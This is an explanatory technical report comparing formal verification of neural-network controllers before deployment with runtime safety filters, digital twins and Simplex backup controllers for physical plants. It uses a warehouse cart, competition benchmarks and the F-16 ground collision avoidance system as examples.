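# Proving an AI controller safe in advance versus checking its actions at runtime with a digital twin

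## The facility, the AI controller and the digital twin

An AI controller is a learned program that continually decides what a physical installation does next, such as how far a valve opens, how fast a pump turns or how hard a cart accelerates. Control engineers call the installation the plant, whether it is a nuclear reactor, a water works or a single warehouse cart. The learned program may run the plant better than the hand-written rules it replaces. But nobody wrote out its behaviour, and good results in ten thousand situations don't show what it will do in the next one. Anyone who wants to leave it in charge of a dangerous plant therefore needs another reason to trust it.

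Engineers can prove, before they switch the controller on, that it never drives a mathematical model of the plant into a forbidden condition. Or they can leave the controller unproven and test each action it proposes on a digital twin, a live model of the plant, just before the action takes effect. Both approaches need a model and an exact definition of what counts as forbidden. Both must also account for the fact that a plant may have broken no limit yet be in a state where no action can stop it from breaking one.

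### The control loop

A controller works in a loop of measuring, proposing an action and acting. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muzy, 2026) describes this loop for an industrial robot on a production line. In every cycle the controller reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors, and a scheduler sets the length of the cycle. With an AI controller, it is useful to treat the computed command as a proposal, because it can then be checked before the plant acts on it. A safety filter is a component that does this check and passes, changes or replaces each proposed action.

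The state of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with future actions and disturbances, determines how the plant will behave. A cart on a straight track needs two numbers, its distance from the wall and its speed. The model car in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), needs five: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. In general, the model has the form dx/dt = f(x, u), which means that the rate at which the state x changes depends on x and on the action u. The action must come from a limited range because brakes, valves and motors have physical limits. Most of the difficulty comes from that restriction, since a cart with infinitely strong brakes could stop anywhere.

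The safe set contains the states in which the plant breaks no safety limit. For example, Wang and colleagues' car must stay inside its race track, turn at no more than 60 degrees a second and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. Because of the minimum speed, the car must not stop even when in doubt, so it needs a path it can keep driving indefinitely. Some industrial processes also have to keep running.

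The papers define "safe set" differently. Wang and colleagues call the states within the limits the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for a smaller set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" for the states within the limits, as this report does.

### Not yet unsafe, already lost

A simple example is a cart in a fenced warehouse, heading straight for a wall. Its only safety limit is that it must not hit the wall, and it can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². From speed v, its shortest stopping distance is v²/2, so doubling its speed from 1 m/s to 2 m/s quadruples the distance it needs, from 0.5 m to 2 m. LaValle (2020) works through the same arithmetic in *The region of inevitable collision* for a point mass whose acceleration must lie between −1 and 1.

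If the cart is 0.4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, it has broken no limit, and an alarm triggered by contact with the wall has not gone off. But even with the brakes fully on, the cart will hit the wall a little over half a second later, at about 0.45 m/s.

Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, formally define it as a state from which the system eventually collides with something, whatever path it follows. For a cart at rest, only the wall itself is off limits, but as the cart's speed rises, these states extend farther from the wall. A crash can also become inevitable far from where it happens. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of branching corridors. Once inside, it may be unable to avoid a crash, in which case every state from which it cannot avoid entering the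 cave is also an inevitable collision state.

So a safety method has to keep the plant in the recoverable set, not just in the safe set for the next instant. The recoverable set is the set of states from which a backup controller can keep the plant within the safe set from then on. A backup controller is a simple controller that brings the plant to a safe condition and keeps it there. For the cart, it could be "brake fully, then stay put". The recoverable set depends on the backup. A gentler backup that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s, so a cart 0.7 m from the wall at that speed is recoverable with the hard-braking backup but not with the gentler one.

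"From then on" means forever, and no simulation can run forever. An invariant set solves this problem. It is a set of states that the plant never leaves under a given controller. The simplest example is a cart parked with its brakes on. Kim and colleagues use this idea to define a backup controller. The backup must keep the plant inside an invariant set once it is there, and it must be able to bring the plant in from the surrounding states within a fixed time, without leaving the safe set on the way. The simulation then only has to cover a finite period, which for the cart means checking whether it can stop before it reaches the wall.

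A set of states can be invariant under one particular controller, or only "control-invariant", meaning that from each state in it some sequence of actions keeps the plant inside. Wang and colleagues use the largest control-invariant set within the limits as an outer boundary, since no action can prevent failure from a state outside it. For the cart, the hard-braking backup reaches that boundary because nothing stops a cart faster than full braking. A cruder backup on a more complicated plant will usually fall short of it, and a filter that relies on that backup will then refuse some harmless actions. The boundary is also far harder to find in general than it is for a cart. Wang and colleagues recommend computing it numerically when the state has few dimensions and the equations are known, and turn to learned approximations for larger systems.

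### What makes a model a digital twin

A digital twin is a model of one particular plant that is updated with live measurements and can predict what the plant will do. For the cart, the measurements reset the model's state, so that each prediction starts from where the cart actually is. They can also correct its parameters, such as how well this cart's brakes grip under today's load. An ordinary simulation starts from an assumed position, load and brake strength, so it describes a typical cart under typical conditions.

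The standard definition of a digital twin, from the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), is a virtual representation that is dynamically updated with data from its physical counterpart, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Two-way interaction between the model and the plant is also central to this definition. The model's output may act on the plant automatically or go to a person who reads the prediction and decides what to do. The term dates from NASA planning work around 2010, but Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, trace the idea to the Apollo programme, whose engineers wanted simulators that took in data from the spacecraft and assessed its health.

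Much of the literature classifies models by how data flow between the plant and the model. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand; *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a car's design drawing as the example. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the plant to the model and nothing flows back, as with the speed and mileage on a car's dashboard. Only a model with automatic flow in both directions counts as a digital twin. This definition is stricter than the National Academies' about people relaying data between the plant and the model.

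A model that decides whether an action goes ahead must send a signal back to the plant. A facility that forbids such signals can still learn a good deal from a digital shadow, which only receives data from the plant, but it cannot run an automatic check on each action. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes one-way flow as typical of nuclear sites, which isolate their systems against cyberattack. PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, is an exception. It was the first in the United States with a licence for fully digital instrumentation and control, and the team linked it to its twin in both directions. One of the paper's requirements for a reactor twin is a forecast long enough to evaluate a recommended action before anyone takes it. The team ran synchronised state estimation and short-term forecasting over a full operating cycle, and left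 autonomous control among the uses to be evaluated later.

Papers use the term "digital twin" inconsistently. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) distinguishes a shadow from a twin and builds a shadow, because security makes control by a twin highly unlikely, but it still uses the word "twin". Papers on runtime safety filters mostly write "prediction model" instead. Their methods owe much to model predictive control, which, as the National Academies point out, combined models and live data in a feedback loop long before the term "digital twin" was in use. This report counts a prediction model as a twin if live measurements keep it in step with the plant, but not if it runs on old assumptions, regardless of the name a paper uses.

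### Two places for the check

Engineers do a proof once, before deployment, but it has to cover all states. For the cart, that means every distance and speed it might start from, every action the AI controller would choose along the way, and every disturbance the model allows. A runtime check covers only the current state and one proposed action, but it must run in every cycle for as long as the plant operates.

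Suppose the cart is 0.6 m from the wall at 1 m/s, the cycle lasts 0.1 s, and the AI controller proposes full acceleration. The cart is currently recoverable, with 10 cm to spare. After one cycle of acceleration, it would be 0.495 m from the wall at 1.1 m/s and would need 0.605 m to stop. A check that tested only for a collision during the cycle would allow the action, but one that also tested whether the backup could still stop the cart afterwards would refuse it and brake instead.

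The runtime check does not require anyone to understand the AI controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without changing the check. An advance proof has to cover the controller itself, which is often a neural network, and a new network needs a new proof. But the runtime check depends on the digital twin, and any error in the twin's prediction or delay in its answer uses up part of the 10 cm margin.

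Checking actions at runtime also requires proof in advance. Wang and colleagues state the condition under which a filtered plant stays safe indefinitely: it must start inside a set of states in which the backup controller can keep it, and the filter must reject every action that fails the test while the backup still passes it. Someone has to establish that set beforehand. The runtime approach therefore moves the burden of proof from the AI controller, which is complicated, to the backup controller, which engineers can keep simple. This is a great advantage for a cart that can brake and park, but may be a much smaller one for a plant with no obvious resting condition.

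Advance proof also depends on things outside the mathematics. Muzy observes that existing formal methods apply mainly to closed systems, where the model is assumed to determine behaviour completely. Muzy also notes that these methods don't specify when a guarantee proved for the model also holds on real hardware, which has limited update rates and imprecise actuators.

### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe system

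*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI broadly enough to cover both approaches. Such a system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier can examine either the AI itself, as in a proof about the controller, or only its output, as in a check on the controller's actions.

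| Part | Proof before deployment | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations of the plant, with a range for each disturbance | The digital twin, which live measurements update |
| Safety specification | The safe set, for all time | The same safe set, which the backup must still be able to respect after the action |
| Verifier | Proof software that covers the AI controller in every allowed state | A program that tests one action from the current state in each cycle |

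The definition is stricter than the table suggests, because it requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. A twin that simulates one best-guess trajectory and finds no collision does not provide a guarantee in this sense, because it makes no allowance for its own error.

Dalrymple and colleagues also combine advance checks with runtime checks. In their self-driving example, runtime monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and the car takes a backup action if they don't. The backup has to meet a smaller specification than the full driving system does, and it relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

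### Why a predictable facility helps

Everything so far depends on the world model, which is much easier to build in some settings than in others. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can sometimes write an adequate one by hand. They cite aircraft and self-driving cars, where engineers have done this because the operating environment was known or controllable. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

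A facility is unusually controllable because its owner can change the plant where the model doesn't fit it. The fence around the warehouse keeps people out of the cart's path, so nobody has to predict their movements. A level floor removes slopes from the equations. A speed limit of 0.5 m/s cuts the stopping distance to 12.5 cm. With measures like these, an advance proof has to cover fewer states and a narrower range of disturbances. They also help the digital twin, because its predictions only have to stay accurate for as long as the cart takes to stop.

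Where people must be accounted for, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing them by a set of possible behaviours and verifying safety against every one. This is sound, but it can make the facility less efficient. For example, a cart that has to allow for somebody stepping out at any point along its route will have to move slowly the whole way.

A facility also becomes less predictable as brakes age, loads change and people move shelves. The National Academies warn that a physical system can end up in states far from those its engineers had in mind when they first verified the model, and that major changes may force them to rebuild the virtual representation. A twin can follow slow drift as long as the measurements reveal it. A proof about a cart that brakes at 1 m/s² no longer applies once the cart can brake at only 0.8 m/s².

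## Proving the controller safe before it runs

An advance proof shows that if the plant behaves as its model allows, the controller never takes it out of the safe set. The guarantee depends on that condition, but it covers every behavior the model allows, whereas even a million simulated runs would leave some untested.

### What goes into the theorem

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the plant as a rule that gives the next state from the present one:

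next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

F describes how the plant moves by itself, u(x) is the action the neural network outputs in state x, and the matrix B determines which parts of the state the action changes. The disturbance ε may take any value in a fixed range, and δ is the length of one control cycle. The network's weights are constants in the formula. The engineers also specify a set of starting states, a number of cycles T and a set of unsafe states. The theorem is that, from every starting state and under every sequence of allowed disturbances, the plant stays out of the unsafe set in cycles 0 to T. Some specifications also require the plant to reach a goal.

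*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a yearly friendly competition for verification software. One car follows another, and a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration. The state consists of each car's position, speed and acceleration. At the start, the follower is 10 to 11 m along the road at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the leader is 90 to 110 m along it at 32 to 32.2 m/s. Then the leader brakes. The four competing programs had to prove that for the next 5 s the gap stays at or above 10 m plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 s. All four proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s.

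The theorem covers every combination of those starting values but assumes no disturbance, so the model has no gusts, slopes or worn tyres. Of the nine benchmark systems that Akinwande and colleagues used, only a small car that drives to a target has any disturbance, and that disturbance never exceeds 0.0001. A real plant needs wider disturbance ranges, which make every method in this section less precise.

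### The cart, by induction

For the cart in the warehouse, a person can write the whole proof by hand. Let d be the gap to the wall and v the speed towards it. The cart can accelerate at up to a and brake at up to b, and the controller picks a new action every D seconds. It may pick any action if

d ≥ vD + aD²/2 + (v + aD)²/(2b)

and must brake fully otherwise. The first two terms on the right are the distance the cart covers in one cycle of full acceleration, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. At v = 1 m/s, with a = b = 1 m/s² and D = 0.1 s, they add up to 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.605 = 0.71 m. The cart could stop in 0.5 m from that speed, so the other 0.21 m is the price of checking only ten times a second. With one check a second the threshold would be 3.5 m.

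The proof shows that at every check the gap is at least the stopping distance, or d ≥ v²/(2b). The engineers make this true at the start, for example by starting the cart from rest. Now suppose it is true at some check.

The worst action is full acceleration, since any other action leaves the cart slower and farther from the wall. In one cycle the cart covers at most vD + aD²/2. If the gap passed the test, the gap that remains is therefore at least (v + aD)²/(2b), which is the stopping distance from the highest speed the cart can have reached. The cart also has enough room to stop at every earlier moment of the cycle, because accelerating for less time uses less room.

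If the gap fails the test, the cart brakes. Slowing from v to a lower speed w takes a distance of (v² − w²)/(2b), which reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the gap stays at least as large as the stopping distance. If the cart stops before the cycle ends, it stays where it is.

In both cases the statement is true at the next check, so it is true at every later check. A gap that is at least the stopping distance can't be negative, so the cart never runs into the wall. The proof holds however long the cart runs, because the same step applies to every cycle.

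The same argument works under a bounded disturbance, with different numbers. If slopes and uneven brakes can add or remove up to 0.1 m/s², then a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, and the threshold rises from 0.71 m to 0.79 m. The argument also holds however the controller picks its action when the gap passes the test, so the same inequality can also serve as a switching rule at runtime.

### Barrier certificates

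The cart's argument becomes a general method once the inequality d ≥ v²/(2b) gives way to an arbitrary function. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B is also at most 0 at the next state, under every allowed disturbance.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant set. The plant starts in that set and can't leave it in any single step, so it never leaves, and the set contains no unsafe state. For the cart, B = v²/(2b) − d works. Verifiers often use a stricter third condition, B(next state) ≤ λB(x) for some constant λ between 0 and 1, because it is a single inequality that applies everywhere. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) states the theorem that if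 such a function exists for a plant under neural control, no trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set.

The step condition can be too strict for a plant that briefly moves towards danger before it recovers. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) therefore defines certificates over K steps, where K = 1 gives the ordinary certificate. The paper also distinguishes "control" certificates, which show that safe inputs exist, from "robust" certificates, whose conditions must hold for every sequence of K inputs.

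Finding B is the hard part. For the cart, it comes from school physics. For plants with polynomial equations, engineers have long used sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation technique, to find polynomial certificates. For more complicated plants, they now train a second neural network to serve as B. Training alone doesn't prove that this network meets the conditions, since it only approximates them, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) warns that learned certificates may fail to guarantee invariance. The usual remedy is a loop in which one program trains a candidate and another looks for a state that violates the conditions. Each such state is added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the second program proves that none exists. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates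 for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, merge the two programs. They compute the training error over whole sets of states instead of sample points, so an error of zero proves that the conditions hold.

A certificate also has to suit the controller. For example, a network might brake at 0.95 m/s² in emergencies where the rule demands 1 m/s². On the edge of the set d ≥ v²/2, only full braking at 1 m/s² is enough, so the proof with that set fails. With the smaller set d ≥ v²/1.8, braking at 0.9 m/s² is enough at the edge, so the proof can succeed. At a speed of 1 m/s, the edge moves from 0.5 m to 0.56 m from the wall.

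### When a neural network chooses the action

The hand-written rule splits the cart's states into two cases, and each takes a few lines of algebra to check. A neural network has far more cases. Most controllers in the benchmarks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives a different linear formula for the network. The cruise-control network has 100 neurons, so it has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Checking a property of such a network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

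Verifiers avoid checking most of the patterns by working with bounds. Suppose that z lies between −1 and 3 over the states in question. The neuron's output is then at least 0 and at most ¾(z + 1), the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. The verifier passes such linear bounds from layer to layer to get a lower and an upper limit on the action. These limits are always valid but may be loose. At z = 0, for example, the line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem at z = 0. The neuron is exactly linear on each side, so this looseness disappears, but the verifier now has two problems to solve instead of one. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound.

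In practice, many neurons never change state within a small region. On the unicycle benchmark, in which a car drives to a target, Akinwande and colleagues found that only 7 of 500 neurons could be either on or off during the first pass.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such verifiers on networks in isolation, and α,β-CROWN came first. The competition's questions have the form "for all these inputs, does the output stay in this range?" *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to put control problems, including barrier function checks, in that form. The step condition fits well because it involves the network only once. Following the plant over time is harder because each action changes the state from which the network computes the next one.

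### Computing everything the plant could do

Closed-loop reachability follows the plant over time without a certificate. It begins with the set of all starting states and computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in one cycle later. It then uses that set to compute the next one, and so on. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the whole period they cover.

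Suppose the cart is 2.0 to 2.2 m from the wall and moving toward it at 0.9 to 1.0 m/s. The verifier bounds the network's output over this whole box of states and calculates an acceleration between −0.2 and 0.1 m/s². The next box, 0.1 s later, therefore spans speeds from 0.88 to 1.01 m/s and distances from about 1.90 to 2.11 m.

The box includes states the cart cannot reach. A sensible controller accelerates when the gap is large, so the 0.1 m/s² probably belongs to the carts that started 2.2 m away, but the calculation also applies it to the carts at 2.0 m. The next step starts from this enlarged box and adds more unreachable states, so after enough steps the box may reach the wall even though no real cart would.

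This excess never makes a proof wrong. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves this by a short induction. The first computed set equals the true starting set. If a computed set contains the true set, its image contains the true set's image, and the next computed set contains both images. The paper's program returns PROVEN if the computed sets satisfy the specification and UNKNOWN otherwise. UNKNOWN gives no information about the plant, because both unsafe controllers and loose calculations produce it.

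Verifiers can tighten the sets in two ways. They can use shapes that preserve which speeds go with which gaps, such as polynomial zonotopes, whose edges can be slanted or curved. Or they can split the starting set and treat each piece separately. With the gap split into 2.0–2.1 m and 2.1–2.2 m, the network's bounds are narrower on each piece, and the calculation for the near carts includes less of the acceleration meant for carts farther away. Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many numbers, since splitting each of twelve numbers into ten pieces makes 10¹² boxes.

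Verifiers can also work backwards from the unsafe states to the initial states that lead to them. Most don't, because propagating sets of states backwards through a neural network is difficult. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis to limit the growth of the forward sets.

A forward calculation with T steps proves safety only for those T steps. The periods in the competition run from 0.4 to 40 s, but a warehouse cart works for years. The calculation can extend to all time if, at some step, the new set lies inside the previous one. Every later set then lies inside that previous set too, so it is invariant, and nobody has to propose a barrier function. This works for plants that settle down, but a cart that keeps visiting different parts of the warehouse may need a certificate instead.

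### How far the tools reach

Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound verifier, in September 2026. They tested it on 12 instances from nine of the 12 benchmark systems in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The competition's organisers used the same 12 systems again in 2026. CLIPPER's results are not directly comparable with the competition's because the competition models the plant as moving continuously, while CLIPPER models it as moving in steps, one per cycle.

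| Benchmark | State numbers | Period | Hidden layers | Sasaki and colleagues, continuous time | Akinwande and colleagues, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 5 × 20 neurons | Proved, 0.1–3.2 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 1 × 500 | Proved, 7–11 s | Proved, 79 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 3 × 64 | Proved, 3–7 s | Proved, 3.5 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 2 × 64 | Proved by two tools, 135 s and 412 s | Proved, 865 s |
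| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2 × 64 | Proved, 2–33 s | Proved, 106 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 100, 100 and 20 | Shown to be false, 2–7 s | Reachable set only, 15 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 3 × 64 | Proved by two tools, 33 s and 3,466 s | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 2 × 256 | No result | No result |

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 instances. It proved six of the eight true specifications and computed reachable sets for the four false ones. CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich and the strongest of the older ones in this test, handled eight. The two extra instances, Airplane and Attitude Control, are among the largest in the suite, but the program immrax also handled both, in 61 s and 20 s against CLIPPER's 15 s and 3.5 s. The Airplane specification is also false, so there was nothing to prove. CLIPPER's advance is that one program now covers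 all ten instances and is much faster than earlier solvers of the same family, two of which needed 3,941 s and 16,348 s on the unicycle. CORA needed only 13 s there because its slanted shapes fit a turning vehicle better than CLIPPER's boxes do.

Even a small system can be hard to prove safe. The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, yet no tool in either test has proved it safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. Frequent control steps also make proofs harder. For a cart that balances a pole, with a controller that acts every 0.02 s, only CORA found a proof, and only after its team shrank the starting ranges to 40% of their original width. The quadrotor proof that took 3,466 s required splitting the problem into 1,024 pieces.

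The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The list of solved instances hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. The main gain was speed. JuliaReach, another of the programs, cut the time for its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

Controllers that work from camera images are much harder to prove safe. Akinwande and colleagues also tried an emergency-braking system whose network receives pictures of the road. Earlier work had divided the system's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, used 374 GPU-hours, and left 3,868 cells neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, the proof, like the cart's, needs no analysis of the network. Not braking is the worst the controller can do, and even then drag slows the car enough to keep it clear of the obstacle. Set propagation through the network could settle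 at most 53 cells, many of which the drag argument also covered. The pictures come from a generative model rather than a camera, so even a complete proof would hold only for roads that look the way the model draws them.

### When the measured state is wrong

All these proofs assume that the network receives the true state, but real controllers work from estimates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that an opponent chooses the estimation error, within a bound. It then computes, on a grid of states, where the opponent can force a failure.

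In the first case, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates its offset and heading from a wing camera, and a simple formula turns these into a steering command. With three state variables and a horizon of 20 s, each calculation takes up to 2 s on a graphics processor. The aircraft's starting state is safe if the estimation errors stay within bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors on test images from a flight simulator, which leaves out about one error in 300. At 99.7%, the original steering formula fails, but a search over its two constants found versions that pass.

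The other case is a lunar rover that drives in the dark, so its position error grows by 0.1 m every second until it turns on its headlights. The calculation covers 5 s. Bounding the neural controller on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and the safety calculation took another 20 s. Lin and colleagues also tested the planner that the network imitates by running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the calculation found, because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way.

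The grid method also gives tighter answers than set propagation. In a simplified rover test, the region that the set-based tool NNV 2.0 marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's. But a grid grows even faster than a collection of boxes as state variables are added. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and the quadrotor's twelve need 10²⁴.

### Safe controllers without a proof

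A controller may be safe even when the attempt to prove it safe fails. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that exact methods may take too long, and fast methods may be too imprecise to find the proof. Better software won't remove the problem entirely, because the exact safety question is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

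Some of the benchmark systems appear to be safe even though the tools could not prove it. The docking spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but its computed reachable set grows without limit. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor safe from the full starting set, but it could when each range in that set was a hundredth as wide. The choice of approximation can also determine whether a proof succeeds. Xie and Alanwar replaced the Taylor polynomials that most tools use with Chebyshev polynomials, which stay accurate over a whole interval rather than only near its centre. Some specifications then changed from UNKNOWN to PROVEN with the same controllers and plants.

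Training controllers that are easy to verify may be more productive. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* does this by computing reachable sets during each round of training and adjusting the network to shrink them. The two navigation controllers in the table suggest how much this can help. Both have the same architecture, plant and task, but one was trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 s to prove the first safe and 2.3 s to prove the second. This is probably the competition's most useful result for a plant owner who wants an advance proof, although it rests on one pair of small networks.

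### Repair and retraining

Sometimes the controller really is unsafe, and the verifier can produce a run that breaks the limit. The airplane benchmark, for example, breaks its limits within 0.7 s from one corner of the starting set. Forbidding the last action before the failure doesn't help if the plant has already left the recoverable set.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards from a failure for a point where a different action would still have worked. It computes reachable sets forward until one contains a failure, then looks for an alternative action at that step. If there is none, it goes back one step at a time, and with each step back it needs an action that lets the plant stay safe for one step longer. If it gets back to the starting set without finding a safe continuation,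 it reports "unknown". If it finds one, it changes the controller in the affected region and resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the change could influence. Repairing two failures may require different actions in the same region, and the method has to reconcile them.

The method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a car. But it works on a special kind of controller, which divides the states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues build theirs as Boolean circuits, so a repair alters a few cells and leaves the rest unchanged. In an ordinary neural network, most weights influence the action in many states, so retraining it to remove one failure can create another elsewhere.

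Retraining the network for any reason also voids the theorem, but how much of the proof has to be redone depends on the method. A reachability proof has to start again from the first cycle, because every set after the starting set depends on the network. Part of a barrier certificate proof still holds. The cart's function v²/(2b) − d doesn't depend on the controller, so the conditions on starting and unsafe states remain true, and the verifier only has to check the step condition for the new network. If that check fails, the engineers need a new certificate or more training.

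On the benchmarks, a new proof takes seconds or minutes, which is acceptable for a controller that changes once a month. The greater risk is that the verification tool can't prove the changed controller safe. JuliaReach proved the robust navigation controller safe in 8 s but could not do so for the standard one, so a change in training can be enough to lose the guarantee. A controller that keeps learning while it runs would need a new proof after every update.

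Parts of old proofs can sometimes be reused. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses intermediate results from earlier runs to answer related questions about the same network, so it helps when the specification changes but not when the weights do. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) covers plants made of many connected parts, such as a line of vehicles. When new vehicles join, the existing ones keep their controllers and some of their certificates, which cuts verification time from 236 s to 61 s. With 50 vehicles, a full round of retraining and verification did not finish in four hours, while a reduced round verified the line in about 18 minutes. This approach could help a facility with a fleet of similar carts, but not one where a single network controls a whole reactor, because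 that network has no separate parts that could stay unchanged.

### The model as a premise

The theorem depends on the model, and in three benchmarks the verdict changes with how the model treats time. Two are controllers for a cart on a spring, and the third is for a pendulum. In the competition, where the plant moves continuously between control steps, several tools proved all three specifications. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with straight-line jumps of 0.5 s for the cart and 0.05 s for the pendulum, as the organisers recommend for discrete-time tools. In that version, sampled runs indicate that all three specifications are false. The pendulum also fails if the network reacts continuously, as in the competition entry from immrax, instead of once per cycle. A verifier can extend a discrete-time proof to continuous motion by adding a bound on the error of each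 jump and another for the time between jumps. Xie and Alanwar describe both bounds but leave them out, so their certificates apply only to the discrete model.

The network in the theorem is also idealised. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones, and that this can change the verdict in cases very close to a limit.

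The rest of the plant has no such short list of corrections. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main obstacles to verification. In one of its cases, engineers tested a robot arm that grasps space debris, and hardware trials revealed limitations related to requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

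AI has made the mathematical work much faster. Axiom Math (October 2026) reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof in 24 days, so a machine-checked proof of a controller's safety, or of the verifier's own code, need no longer take specialists years. But the braking rate b is an assumption in such a proof, and only measurements on the cart can show whether it is correct.

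## Switching to a verified backup controller

The proof about the cart holds for any controller, provided that something forces full braking whenever the gap to the wall is too short. A small program between the AI controller and the motors can do this by checking the gap and the speed against the inequality from the proof ten times a second. If the gap is long enough, the program lets the AI controller's action through. Otherwise, it applies the brakes. The proof covers the test and the brakes, so the AI controller can be a network of any size that nobody has analysed.

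Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) trace it to 1994 work by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. Sha's group wanted to try out new, complicated controllers on dangerous equipment and later to upgrade control software while the plant kept running. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

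The architecture combines an unproven AI controller, a verified backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call an action unrecoverable if it could put the plant, one time step later, in a state from which the backup is not guaranteed to keep it safe. The decision module hands control to the backup as soon as the AI controller proposes such an action. A plant that starts in the recoverable set (the states from which the backup is guaranteed to keep it safe) therefore stays there.

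### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

F-16 fighters have carried a switch of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since autumn 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot did not respond to a voice warning in the cockpit or to the instructor shouting over the radio. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

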